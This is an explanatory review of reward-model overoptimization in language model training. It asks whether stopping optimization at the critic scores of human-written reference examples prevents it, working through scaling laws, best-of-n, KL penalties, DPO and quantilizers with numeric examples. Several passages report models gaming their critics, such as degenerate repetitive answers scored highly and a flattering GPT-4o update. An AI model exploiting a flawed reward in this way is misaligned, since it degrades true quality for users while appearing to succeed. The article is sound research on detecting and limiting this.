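# Does stopping at the scores of trusted examples prevent overoptimization of a learned critic?

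## Learned critics, trusted examples and the rule of stopping at their scores

A learned critic is a model that gives an output a single score, in place of a human judge. Developers use critics because human judgment is slow and expensive, while a critic can score every output in a long training run. The best-known kind is the reward model, which chatbot developers train on people's choices between pairs of answers. Other critics include value models, which estimate how well a half-finished attempt will turn out, and energy functions, which rate how plausible a whole output is.

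The critic gives a proxy score, which stands in for the true quality that developers want. Raising the proxy score far enough often lowers true quality. One proposed remedy uses trusted examples, such as answers written by people. Developers score these examples with the same critic and do not optimize past those scores.

### Overoptimization

Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024) report an extreme case in *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*. They trained a 1.4-billion-parameter language model against a critic, a reward model with 70 million parameters. A 7-billion-parameter "gold" reward model, itself trained on human preferences, stood in for true quality. When a prompt asked for an example of a company that gives back to the community, the heavily optimized language model named none. It gave vague advice about donations and sponsorships, then fell into a loop of phrases like "ensure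 quality and quality and ensure compliance". The critic scored this answer at 7.1, and the gold model scored it at −0.9.

The gold model labelled the comparisons used to train the small critic, so the training labels were good. Even so, the proxy score kept rising throughout the training run, while the gold score collapsed after a few thousand steps. Yang and colleagues point to outputs far from the critic's training data, where its scores are least reliable.

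Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, call this pattern overoptimization. The test for it in Wahi (2026), *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, requires both that the average proxy score rise and that average true quality fall between one stage of optimization and the next. A critic that scores every output three points too high is wrong about all of them but does no harm, because it still ranks them correctly.

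Overoptimization is also different from overfitting. Lambert explains in *Over Optimization* that an overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new ones by the same measure. An overoptimized model gets better at what the critic measures, even on new prompts, but the measure is flawed.

Overoptimization also appears when human raters, rather than gold models, judge the outputs. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models to summarize Reddit posts. Light optimization improved the summaries, but heavy optimization made them worse, until the critic's scores were negatively correlated with the raters' preferences. The critic's error can be as mundane as giving high scores to answers containing apologies, which a reward model had learned to do in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026). Such errors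 can also reach the public, as when an April 2025 update made OpenAI's GPT-4o flatter its users absurdly. Lambert notes that offline benchmarks had looked good beforehand, though expert testers had said the model "felt off".

In the simulations of *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), overoptimization shrank with each round of retraining the critic on fresh outputs, but the gains began to level off after three rounds and the problem never went away. This is a reason to limit optimization against any given critic.

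### Why the scores have no zero

To build a reward model, developers usually take a language model and attach a small output layer that produces one number. People then compare answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The standard assumption, known as the Bradley-Terry model, is that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B depends on the gap between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

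Equal scores mean even odds. A gap of 2 points means that A wins about 88 percent of the time, and a gap of 7 points about 99.9 percent. Training adjusts the critic to make the recorded human choices as likely as possible, which amounts to minimizing the average of this loss over all the comparisons:

loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

Here x is the prompt. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 100 to every score leaves the loss unchanged, as Lambert (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. A score of 7.1 is therefore meaningful only in comparison with the scores the same critic gives other outputs.

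Developers set the zero point of a critic's scores by convention. Stiennon and colleagues shifted their critic's scores so that the human-written reference summaries averaged 0. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, did the same with answers written by its hired labelers. Gao and colleagues instead set zero at the average score of the model before optimization. In the first two cases, a positive score means that an output scored higher than the average trusted example, although neither team stopped optimizing at zero.

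The loss only compares answers to the same prompt, so it also allows a different constant to be added to the scores for each prompt. Training therefore doesn't guarantee that a score of 3 means the same thing for a poem as for an answer about tax law. This matters for any rule that pools trusted examples from many prompts into a single threshold.

### Two ways to optimize against a critic

Both methods start from a base policy, meaning the model's distribution of outputs before any optimization against the critic. Researchers usually measure how far optimization has moved from it with the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence. For a new distribution P and a base distribution Q, this is

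KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) log(P(y) / Q(y))

where the sum runs over all possible outputs y. It is zero when the two distributions are identical, and it grows large when P often produces things that Q almost never does. People call it a distance, but it is not symmetric. If Q is a fair coin and P lands heads 90 percent of the time, KL(P‖Q) is 0.37, while KL(Q‖P) is 0.51. With language models nobody can sum over every possible text, so developers sample outputs from P and average log P(y) − log Q(y).

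Best-of-n is the simpler method. It draws n outputs from the base policy and returns the one with the highest proxy score, leaving the model itself untouched. The usual formula for how far this moves the output distribution is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

which gives 0.64 for n = 4, 5.9 for n = 1,000 and about 10 for n = 60,000, the largest n that Gao and colleagues tried. Strictly, this is an upper bound, as *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves. The true value can be much lower if the base policy often repeats itself: a model that always gives the same answer has a KL divergence of zero however many samples one draws.

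Reinforcement learning changes the model's parameters, making high-scoring outputs more likely. To keep the model from drifting too far, developers usually subtract a KL penalty from the score. In the form that Stiennon and colleagues used, the model trains on

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))

where π is the model in training, π₀ is the base policy and β sets the strength of the penalty. They give two reasons for the penalty: it keeps the model from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps outputs close to those the critic saw in training. According to Lambert, most implementations as of 2026 still use some version of it.

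The penalty slows the rise in the score but does not cap it. The policy that maximizes this objective multiplies each output's base probability by exp(r/β), then rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. The factor exp(r/β) keeps growing however high the score r gets. With β = 1, an output scoring 7.1 gains a factor of about 1,200 over an output scoring 0. Doubling β reduces that to about 35.

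Distance from the base policy is also an unreliable guide to how much the critic overrates a policy. In a three-output example of Wahi's, the critic overstates the true quality of a policy at a KL divergence of 0.280 by 0.15, and that of another at only 0.013 by 0.40, because the second policy's small shift is directly towards the output that the critic overrates. Gao and colleagues found that best-of-n and reinforcement learning look much more alike when one plots true quality against the proxy score than against KL divergence, which is some reason to limit the score itself.

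### The proposal

Setting the limit takes three steps.

1. Collect m trusted examples, the reference data, and score each one with the critic that will guide the optimization.

2. Put the m scores in order. Their spread is the reference score distribution.

3. Choose a quantile of that distribution as the threshold. With 200 examples, the median is the midpoint of the scores, and the 95th percentile is the 190th score from the bottom. (Which quantile to choose is a hard question in its own right.)

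The developer then needs a rule for what happens at the threshold. The four candidates treat high scores very differently. Suppose the threshold is 2 and an output scores 7.1, like the repetitive answer above.

The exclusion rule discards every output that scores above the threshold of 2. It therefore discards the output that scored 7.1, and another output that scored 1.9 is preferred to it.

The clipping rule lowers every score above the threshold to the threshold. If the threshold is 2, an output that scores 7.1 gets min(7.1, 2) = 2, the same as an output that scores exactly 2.

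The target rule penalizes distance from a reference score in either direction. With a squared penalty and a reference score of 2, an output scoring 7.1 gets −(7.1 − 2)² = −26.01, far worse than the −4 for an output scoring 0.

The halting rule ends optimization once the average score reaches the threshold, but it does not cap individual scores. If one output scores 7.1 and nine others each score 1, the average is (7.1 + 9)/10 = 1.61, so optimization continues and the 7.1 counts in full.

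*Countering Reward Over-optimization in LLM with Demonstration-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Rita, Strub and colleagues, 2024) develops a version of the target rule. It sets a separate target for each prompt, the critic's score for a human demonstration, and trains the model on minus the squared gap between its own score and that target. This also avoids the problem of comparing scores across prompts. The paper contrasts its method with earlier work by Moskovitz and colleagues, who looked for proxy points, the proxy scores at which true quality peaks. Finding those points requires measuring true quality, while scoring a demonstration requires only the critic.

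The AI safety blog post *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* proposes capping optimization according to how reliable the proxy is, using a "quantilizer", a procedure that picks at random from the top fraction of a base distribution. Best-of-n with clipped scores does much the same thing when n is large, because nearly every batch contains several outputs at or above the threshold. These outputs all tie, and the procedure picks one of them at random.

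### What would count as success

A rule of this kind should pass two tests. First, once the proxy score reaches the threshold, further optimization under the rule should leave true quality no worse than it was at that point. Second, true quality should end close to the best level that optimization could have reached without the rule. If the critic is bad enough, that best level may be the starting level.

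Another small example of Wahi's shows how the rules can differ on these tests. Of five possible outputs, the best has a true quality of 0.90 and a base probability of 16 percent. The most common, at 50 percent, is worthless. Critic A overrates two rare outputs of low quality, while critic B overrates the most common one. Wahi uses the example to compare optimization methods and does not apply stopping rules to it, but doing so takes little arithmetic. Suppose the best output is the trusted example, so that its score (0.80 from critic A, 0.85 from critic B) is the threshold.

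| Best-of-n with | True quality, critic A | True quality, critic B |
|---|---|---|
| One draw, no selection | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| No limit, very large n | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Exclusion, very large n | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Clipping, very large n | 0.79 | 0.22 |
| Target, very large n | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Halting | 0.67 (at n = 10) | 0.10 (at n = 3) |

With critic A, every rule beats unlimited selection by a wide margin. Halting stops almost exactly where unlimited best-of-n does best, at 0.68. With critic B, clipping and halting both end up worse than no selection at all. The worthless output scores just above the trusted one, so clipping gives them the same score, and the worthless one is selected in most ties because it is more common. Halting trivially passes the first test, since nothing happens after it stops, but it fails the second because the starting policy was the best one available.

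The perfect results for exclusion and target make both look somewhat better than they are, because only one output in this example has the trusted score, and it happens to be the best one. In real text, many outputs share any given score, some of them bad, and no rule based on the score alone can separate the good from the bad.

The second test can also fail because the trusted examples are not good enough. Human raters preferred summaries from Stiennon and colleagues' 1.3-billion-parameter model to the human-written references 61 percent of the time. They preferred those from the 6.7-billion-parameter model about 65 percent of the time, even after a correction for length. If the critic's scores agreed with those judgments, stopping at the average reference score would have prevented part of a real improvement.

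Wahi holds that stopping rules in general need protected evidence of true quality, because quality may start to fall well before the proxy score levels off. Trusted examples only partly meet this need. Somebody judged them to be good without relying on the critic, but that judgment does not cover new outputs that match their scores.

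## How true quality changes as the critic's score rises

Stopping at the reference score works well only if true quality peaks near that score. Finding the peak requires measuring true quality repeatedly during optimization. Gao and colleagues did this with a gold model in place of human raters, and many later studies follow their design.

### The founding experiment

Their gold model was the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project. For the base policies, the team fine-tuned GPT-3 models on human demonstrations. They sampled 100,000 pairs of outputs from a base policy and labelled the output with the higher gold score in each pair as preferred. They held back a tenth of these comparisons for testing and trained critics of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. The team then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each critic and tracked the gold score.

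Averaged over many prompts, the gold score rose smoothly and then fell. The pattern is much less regular on single prompts. One prompt, tested with a 12-million-parameter critic, was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 answers, by the critic's score, was "A sponge", which scored 0.23 with the critic and 0.48 with the gold model. The best of 100 was a sentence about a tornado, which scored 0.90 and −0.34. The best of 30,000 was about potholes and scored 0.95 and 0.55. The gold model is also an imperfect measure of quality, since it scored the pothole answer higher than "A sponge".

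### Two laws and their peaks

Gao and colleagues found that simple formulas fit the average gold score well if one measures optimization by d, the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy:

Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

R is the gain in average gold score over the base policy. The constants α and β differ between methods and critics (this β is not the strength of the KL penalty). Roughly, α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β sets how strongly overoptimization then lowers it.

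Gao and colleagues attribute β mostly to outputs unlike those in the critic's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the critic may keep rewarding length after it stops improving quality. Random noise in the scores would slow the rise in quality but would not by itself cause a fall.

The team chose the best-of-n law after seeing results only up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning law is less reliable near d = 0, because its slope there is infinite. The team tried alternatives without this flaw, but these fit the data or extrapolated worse, or needed an extra constant.

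Setting the slope of each curve to zero gives the peak. For best-of-n:

α − 2βd = 0, so d = α/(2β) and R = α²/(4β)

For reinforcement learning:

α − β log d − β = 0, so d = exp(α/β − 1) and R = β exp(α/β − 1)

In a best-of-n example with invented constants, both critics have α = 1, but the weaker one has β = 0.25 and the better one has β = 0.20.

| n | KL | d | Gain in true quality, weaker critic | Gain in true quality, better critic |
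|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.20 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 | 1.16 |

True quality peaks at d = 1/(2 × 0.25) = 2, or about 147 samples, with the weaker critic, and at d = 2.5, or about 1,400 samples, with the better one. Cutting β by a fifth therefore moves the peak to almost ten times as many samples and raises the gain there by a quarter.

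The curve is fairly flat near its peak, which helps any stopping rule. Under the best-of-n law, stopping at a fraction x of the peak distance captures 1 − (1 − x)² of the possible gain. Stopping 30 percent short of the peak distance or 30 percent past it still captures 91 percent of the gain, and stopping halfway captures 75 percent.

### What moves the peak

In the experiments, β fell smoothly as the critic grew, so with larger critics true quality peaked higher and after more optimization. For reinforcement learning, α hardly depended on the critic's size, so β determined where the peak was. The distance to the peak is exponential in α/β, so a small change in β can move the peak a long way. With α = 1, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from a KL divergence of 7.4 to 20.

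More training data for the critic also helped, though the constants followed a less regular pattern. Below about 2,000 comparisons, critics of every size did little better than chance. Training once on four times as many comparisons made a clear difference, but training four times on the same 2,000 did not help. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) points out that a larger critic is not always an option, because developers usually build critics from extensively pretrained language models.

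Policy size mattered much less. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimization than the 1.2-billion-parameter one, because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

Neither law includes the reference data's score, so neither implies that true quality peaks at that score. Suppose, for example, that the weaker critic's average score rises by 1.2 for every unit of d. (Gao and colleagues found a roughly linear rise, though a straight line did not fit well enough to be useful for prediction.) The peak is then at a proxy score of 2.4. If the reference examples average 1.2, the halting rule stops at d = 1 and gets 75 percent of the possible gain. If they average 3.6, it stops at d = 3 and again gets 75 percent, this time because it stops after the peak. If the better critic is used instead and the references still average 1.2, the rule still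 stops at d = 1 but gets only 64 percent of the possible gain, because the peak is now farther away.

One reason to expect some connection between the two is that the critic's training data often include the reference examples. In Stiennon and colleagues' summarization work, about 28,000 of the roughly 65,000 comparisons included a human-written reference summary. Training on these comparisons makes the critic's scores for human summaries more trustworthy, but not its scores for unfamiliar outputs.

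### Plotting quality against the critic's score

The finding most favourable to score-based stopping comes from comparing the two optimization methods. Reinforcement learning moves much further from the base policy than best-of-n for the same improvement. Without a penalty, its KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps. Stiennon and colleagues' final 6.7-billion-parameter policy had a KL divergence of 14 from its starting point. By the usual formula, best-of-n would need about 3 million samples per prompt to move that far. So a KL limit that suits one method is likely to be badly wrong for the other.

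This is why it matters that best-of-n and reinforcement learning look much more alike in Gao and colleagues' plot against the proxy score. Stiennon and colleagues had already found that human judges rated summaries from the two methods similarly at a given average proxy score, although reinforcement learning had moved further in KL. They mention this in an appendix without showing the data.

If this holds generally, a developer could set one score limit for a critic and use it with either reinforcement learning or best-of-n. But the match is only approximate. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning at first needed a higher proxy score than best-of-n to reach the same gold score, and later peaked at a higher gold score.

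They ran most of their reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, then varied the penalty's strength in a separate experiment. The gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved. A stronger penalty made the policy settle sooner, which they describe as "akin to early stopping". They warn that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings that developers choose before training.

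The penalty raised the proxy score at the same KL divergence without measurably improving the gold score. Two runs against the same critic can therefore reach the same proxy score with different true quality. If neither has reached its peak true quality, the penalized run will have a lower KL divergence and be worse. A score limit chosen for runs without a penalty would then stop a penalized run too early.

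### Theory and human ratings near the start

Gao and colleagues found their formulas by trial and error. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, derive one of the same form for very light optimization. They consider a fixed pool of outputs and give each one a weight proportional to exp(t × proxy score), where t sets the strength of optimization. For small KL divergences, the gain in true quality is approximately

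gain ≈ A√KL + B·KL

This is the best-of-n law with A in place of α and B in place of −β. A equals √2 times the correlation between proxy score and true quality, times the standard deviation of true quality. With a correlation of 0.5 and a KL divergence of 0.08, the first term gives a gain of 0.2 standard deviations. B depends on the true quality of outputs with extreme proxy scores, so two critics with the same overall correlation can have different values of B.

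Choi and colleagues tested the formula on human ratings of summaries, translations and stories. They estimated A and B from 30 percent of the items and predicted the gain on the rest. For summaries at a KL divergence of 0.10, the actual gain averaged 0.215 rating points. The average error was 0.017 points with both terms and 0.031 with only the first.

This supports the curve's early shape with real human judgments, but it cannot locate the peak. Choi and colleagues checked the formula mainly up to a KL divergence of 0.10, which even best-of-2 usually exceeds. They stress that a negative B means the gains are starting to level off, not that quality will later collapse.

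### How much optimization the critic's training data can support

Gao and colleagues left open how the peak depends on the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose an answer. If M is the number of comparisons used to train the critic and K is the permitted KL divergence, the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

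In a simplified model, the true quality of each possible output is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Two separate limits apply.

1. Moving a KL divergence of K from a base policy that knows nothing about quality can gain at most σ√(2K).

2. M comparisons involve at most 2M different outputs, and the data carry no information about any others. If a fraction p of outputs are suitable answers to a given prompt, there are on average at most 2pM candidates to choose from. The best of N normal draws is about σ√(2 log N) above average, so the gain can be at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

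The smaller limit applies, so the permitted KL divergence should grow with log(pM). A tighter limit wastes data, and a looser one risks overoptimization. Aouad and colleagues also prove that, for suitably chosen comparisons, some critic and base policy come within a constant factor of this bound, even when the preference labels are noisy.

They used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and critics with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They trained the critics on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and drew 8,192 answers to each of 128 test prompts. For each critic, they found the value of n with the highest average gold score, then checked how that peak grew with M.

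For the smallest critic with noise-free labels, √log M accounted for 99.2 percent of the variation in peak quality, compared with 99.0 percent for log M, 80.3 percent for √M and 57.1 percent for M. Peak quality clearly grows logarithmically, but these results don't show whether the formula should include the square root. With noisy labels, log M fitted this critic's results slightly better. For the larger critics with noise-free labels, √log M fitted better by a small but statistically significant margin.

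More data helps only slowly in either case. Increasing the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 raises √log M only from 2.5 to 3.6. The results also held when the team reweighted the sampled answers by exp(t × proxy score), which imitates ideal reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. The team left human preferences and actual policy training to future work.

The new law gives the best gain available within a given KL limit but not how far quality falls when optimization goes too far, so Gao and colleagues' curves are still needed for that. For a score-based rule, the main lesson is that the right amount of optimization depends on how much data trained the critic. Adding comparisons raises the achievable peak in quality but doesn't improve the human demonstrations, so a threshold that gives up little quality with a poorly trained critic may give up a lot with a well-trained one.

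### Overoptimization without a separate critic

Some training methods skip the critic and learn directly from pairs of preferred and rejected outputs. The best known is direct preference optimization (DPO). It uses the same Bradley-Terry loss as a reward model, but with an implicit score computed from the policy itself:

r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, on the Reddit summarization task. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, each with seven values of β, the strength of the KL penalty. They measured quality by how often GPT-4 judged a model's summary better than the human-written one.

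Win rates rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. With weak penalties, most runs of the largest model did best after training on only a quarter of the data. The 1-billion-parameter model deteriorated almost immediately, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model trained with IPO showed little or no overoptimization. Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning law fitted the win rates well. A quadratic in d, the form of their best-of-n law, fitted about as well, so these results are not evidence for one formula over the other.

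Rafailov and colleagues use a three-answer example to explain how a method can overoptimize a critic it never queries. Suppose the data contain two comparisons, one preferring answer 1 to answer 2 and the other the reverse. The loss is minimized whenever the two answers are equally likely, so it is just as low when each has a probability of one half as when both have a probability of zero and a third answer, which nobody judged, has a probability of one. In real training, too, probability can shift towards outputs that the preference data do not cover.

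DPO can also use a judge to compare new outputs during training. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, used this method to train story-writing models with judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. A 32-billion-parameter gold judge, trained on Reddit votes, rated the results on the Elo scale used in chess. Larger judges generally led to higher peak ratings, as Gao and colleagues found for critics.

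Some runs declined sharply after their peak. One 4-billion-parameter policy, whose judge reasoned before giving a verdict, reached a rating of 803 and then fell to 501. With such judges, larger policies peaked sooner. The 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at about step 130 and the 4-billion one at about step 320, while smaller policies peaked near the end of the 460-step window. Gao and colleagues found that policy size barely moved the peak, but they measured its position in KL divergence rather than training steps.

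A judge's accuracy on a fixed test set poorly predicted how well it worked in training. In one experiment, a judge with 79.2 percent accuracy produced a better policy than a later version of the same judge with 82.3 percent. A stronger restraining penalty did not help. Of the five strengths Raychev and colleagues tried, the weakest gave the highest gold rating, about three times that of the strongest.

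When the gold rating peaked in one highly rated run, 94 percent of the stories had the same opening line. Many readers would probably say that optimization had already gone too far by then, so the gold rating can peak later than the quality people actually want.

### Other shapes of curve

The gold score also rises and then falls with newer kinds of reward. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) studies training in which a model earns reward by meeting a list of written criteria. On medical questions outside the training distribution, the gold score peaked at 31.2 percent around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score kept rising to 72 percent. On science questions, the gold score fell by 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

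With an imperfect critic, true quality can also follow three other curves, according to an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues that Wahi cites. It can improve throughout, decline from the start, or decline and then recover. If it improves throughout, any limit that stops optimization early only reduces the final quality. If it declines from the start, as with critic B in the previous section's example, optimizing up to the reference score makes quality worse. A developer who sees only the proxy score cannot tell these cases apart, because that score rises in all of them.

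### Where the reference examples fall on the curve

No published study appears to mark the proxy scores of demonstrations on a curve like the one Gao and colleagues plotted. This is surprising, since it would take only one extra pass of the critic over the demonstrations. Gao and colleagues already had human demonstrations, which they used to fine-tune their base policies.

Stiennon and colleagues came closest to testing this, since zero on their critic's scale is the average score of the human reference summaries. Their plot covers policies trained with a range of penalty strengths. It shows how often people preferred the model's summary to the reference as the KL divergence grows, and how often the critic predicted they would. It does not show the average critic score at which human preference peaked, which would have to be compared with zero. It also covers only one task and an early version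 of their critic.

In Rafailov and colleagues' plots, a win rate of 50 percent marks human quality, because it means that GPT-4 judges the model's summaries to be as good as the human ones. But the win rate measures true quality, and a stopping rule needs a proxy score.

DPO's implicit score cannot fill the gap. When training starts, π equals π₀, so every output has an implicit score of zero. The average score of the model's own outputs is then β·KL(π‖π₀), which is never negative. If the base policy was first trained to imitate the preferred summaries in the dataset, their average score is approximately −β·KL(π₀‖π), which is never positive. With those summaries as the reference data, the model would match their average score before the first training step and exceed it afterward. The halting rule would therefore allow no training, even though moderate training improved the win rate.

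## What a typical score guarantees about an output

When a new output gets the same critic score as the median human demonstration, what that score implies about its true quality depends on how the developer produced the output. If the developer sampled it from a fixed base policy and chose it by score alone, its expected quality equals the average quality of the base policy's outputs at that score. If training changed the policy to reach that score, the output could be of any quality.

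### Choosing by score from a fixed policy

Take a single prompt. A sampler draws n outputs independently from the base policy, and a selection rule picks one using only the proxy scores, breaking ties at random. Let m(s) be the average true quality of the base policy's outputs that score s. Then

expected quality = Σ P(the chosen output scores s) × m(s)

where the sum runs over all possible scores. The proof has two steps.

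1. Imagine knowing the n scores but not the texts. Because the draws are independent, each unseen text is still a random draw from the base policy's outputs with that score.

2. The rule uses only the scores, so knowing which output it picked gives no further information about the text. If the chosen output scores s, it is a random draw from the base policy's outputs that score s, and its expected quality is m(s).

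Selection therefore changes how often each score occurs, but not the mix of outputs at each score. This holds for any n, for the exclusion and clipping rules, and for a sampler that keeps drawing until an output's score falls in a chosen range.

The guarantee fails if anything besides the score influences the choice. For example, preferring the longer of two tied outputs changes the mix of outputs with that score. A search that uses the scores of unfinished outputs to decide what to sample next can also change the mix. The proof does not apply to reinforcement learning because it changes the policy itself.

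Even where the guarantee holds, m(s) describes the base policy's outputs, not the reference data. A human demonstration may be much better than the average model output with the same score. Developers can estimate m(s) by asking people to rate ordinary outputs, and the estimate stays valid however many outputs they later draw. But they need to take care when pooling prompts, because most of the base policy's high-scoring outputs may come from easy prompts, whereas best-of-n with a large n finds high-scoring outputs for hard prompts too.

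### A four-output example

Suppose the base policy can produce only four outputs, and the median score of the reference data is 2.

| Output | Proxy score | True quality | Base probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.3 | 0.60 |
| B | 2 | 0.7 | 0.29 |
| C | 2 | 0 | 0.01 |
| E | 3 | 0.1 | 0.10 |

Average quality is 0.3 at a score of 1 and 0.1 at a score of 3. At a score of 2 it is (0.29 × 0.7 + 0.01 × 0)/0.30, or about 0.68, because B is 29 times as common as C. Several ways of optimizing give these results:

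| Method | Average proxy score | True quality |
|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 1.5 | 0.393 |
| Best-of-n, no limit, very large n | 3 | 0.1 |
| Best-of-n with exclusion, very large n | 2 | 0.68 |
| Best-of-n with clipping, very large n | 2.25 (before clipping) | 0.53 |
| Best-of-3, no limit | 2.06 | 0.44 |
| Policy trained to produce only C | 2 | 0 |
| Policy trained to produce A and E equally often | 2 | 0.2 |

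With exclusion and many samples, some output in the batch almost always scores 2, and that output is B about 97 percent of the time. With clipping, B, C and E tie, so the expected quality is their average weighted by base probability, which is (0.29 × 0.7 + 0.10 × 0.1)/0.40 = 0.53.

The halting rule also does fairly well with best-of-n. The average score first reaches 2 at n = 3, where quality is 0.44, the highest that unlimited best-of-n achieves at any n. But the same rule would accept a trained policy that always produces C, because that policy's average score is 2.

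The C policy and best-of-n with exclusion can't be told apart by their scores, since every output from either one scores 2. Matching the whole reference score distribution would not help, because a policy could match it while producing the worst available output at each score. Training would probably settle on B in this example, since B is much more common at the start. But a policy can learn habits that raise its scores on other prompts, such as using a stock phrase that the critic overrates, and carry them over to this one.

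Small changes to the selection procedure also affect quality. If the developer removes duplicates before breaking ties, a large batch contains one B and one C at a score of 2. The developer then picks each half the time, and quality under exclusion falls from 0.68 to 0.35.

### How much selection can magnify a rare harm

Picking at random from the outputs in some range of scores has a simple effect on probabilities. If the base policy lands in the range with probability q, each output in the range becomes 1/q times as likely, and every other output becomes impossible. For any cost c(y) that is never negative,

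E[c | score in range] = Σ π₀(y) c(y) / q ≤ E₀[c] / q

Here π₀ is the base policy, E₀ is the average under that policy, and the sum runs over outputs in the range. The inequality holds because the full average also includes the costs of outputs outside the range.

In the example, a range containing only the score 2 has q = 0.30, so C can become at most 3.3 times as likely, rising from 1 percent to 3.3 percent. The policy trained to produce only C makes C 100 times as likely, even though its outputs also score 2.

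The bound covers any cost, including harms nobody has thought of, but it is useful mainly for rare ones. If the cost is the shortfall from a perfect quality of 1, its average under the base policy is 0.607, so the bound is 0.607/0.30 = 2.02. That is uninformative because the shortfall cannot exceed 1. But for a disaster that the base policy causes once in a million outputs, selection with q = 0.01 raises the rate to at most one in 10,000.

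For a stopping rule, the guarantee depends on q, the base policy's probability of landing in the range. If the demonstrations score far higher than the model's usual outputs, only one base output in 10,000 may land in the middle tenth of the reference score distribution. Selection could then make a harmful output 10,000 times as likely, and it would need about 10,000 draws to find anything in the range. Best-of-n has a second bound that does not depend on the scores. It can make an output at most n times as likely, since one of the n draws has to produce it.

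### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor's quantilizer, which picks at random from the top fraction q of a base distribution, relies on the same bound. Its expected cost is at most 10 times that of the base distribution for q = 0.1, and at most 100 times for q = 0.01 (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *New paper*, 2015).

In the four-output example, a 0.4-quantilizer chooses among B, C and E in their base proportions, so its quality is 0.53, the same as clipping with a very large n. A 0.1-quantilizer always returns E.

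Quantilizers keep the highest-scoring outputs, which the exclusion rule discards. Taylor proved that keeping them maximizes the average proxy score when a developer requires that no conceivable cost exceed 1/q times its base level. Under that requirement, no output may become more than 1/q times as likely, because the entire cost might come from that one output. The highest average proxy score then comes from giving the top-scoring outputs as much probability as this limit allows, which is what a quantilizer does.

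Discarding the top scores therefore adds no protection if errors could be anywhere. It is justified only if we assume that the critic's worst errors are concentrated among its highest scores. E fits this assumption, but C does not.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, turns the bound on costs into a guarantee about true quality. Let true quality be the proxy score plus a hidden part that the proxy leaves out. If the hidden part is never positive and averages at least −k under the base distribution, then

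expected true quality ≥ expected proxy score − k/q

Suppose base scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and k = 0.02. The top fraction q has an average score of 1 − q/2, so the guaranteed quality is 1 − q/2 − 0.02/q. This is highest, at 0.80, when q = 0.2. It falls to 0.48 when copying the base distribution (q = 1) and to about −1 when sampling only from the top 1% (q = 0.01).

The best q therefore depends on k, the average hidden loss, which cannot be determined from the proxy scores or the reference scores. *Embedded Agency* (2019) leaves open how to estimate the expected error or choose an acceptable level of risk.

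The guarantee also depends on the hidden part having an upper limit. Suppose the hidden part is +1,000 for half of the base outputs and −1,000 for the other half. Its average is zero, so k = 0, but a 0.5-quantilizer might keep only the bad half. Carey shows that when the hidden part has no limit in either direction, only pure imitation has a guarantee.

Carey also tested quantilizers in three simulated environments, with human play as the base distribution:

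- In a driving task, the proxy was how far right the car was, and the true aim was to finish quickly.
- In a hopping task, the proxy was how far the robot leaned forward, and the true aim was to stay up and cover distance.
- In video pinball, the proxy was the game score, and true quality included a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers.

Ordinary reinforcement learning scored well on the proxy but badly on true quality in all three tasks, and the quantilizers beat it each time. A 0.01-quantilizer was also much better than plain imitation at hopping, but the quantilizers were somewhat worse than imitation at driving and pinball. Pinball was the only task in which the guarantee applied in theory. However, Carey's quantilizers were neural networks trained to copy the best demonstrations, so they only approximated true quantilizers. The top 1 percent of the 380 pinball demonstrations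 is also only about four games.

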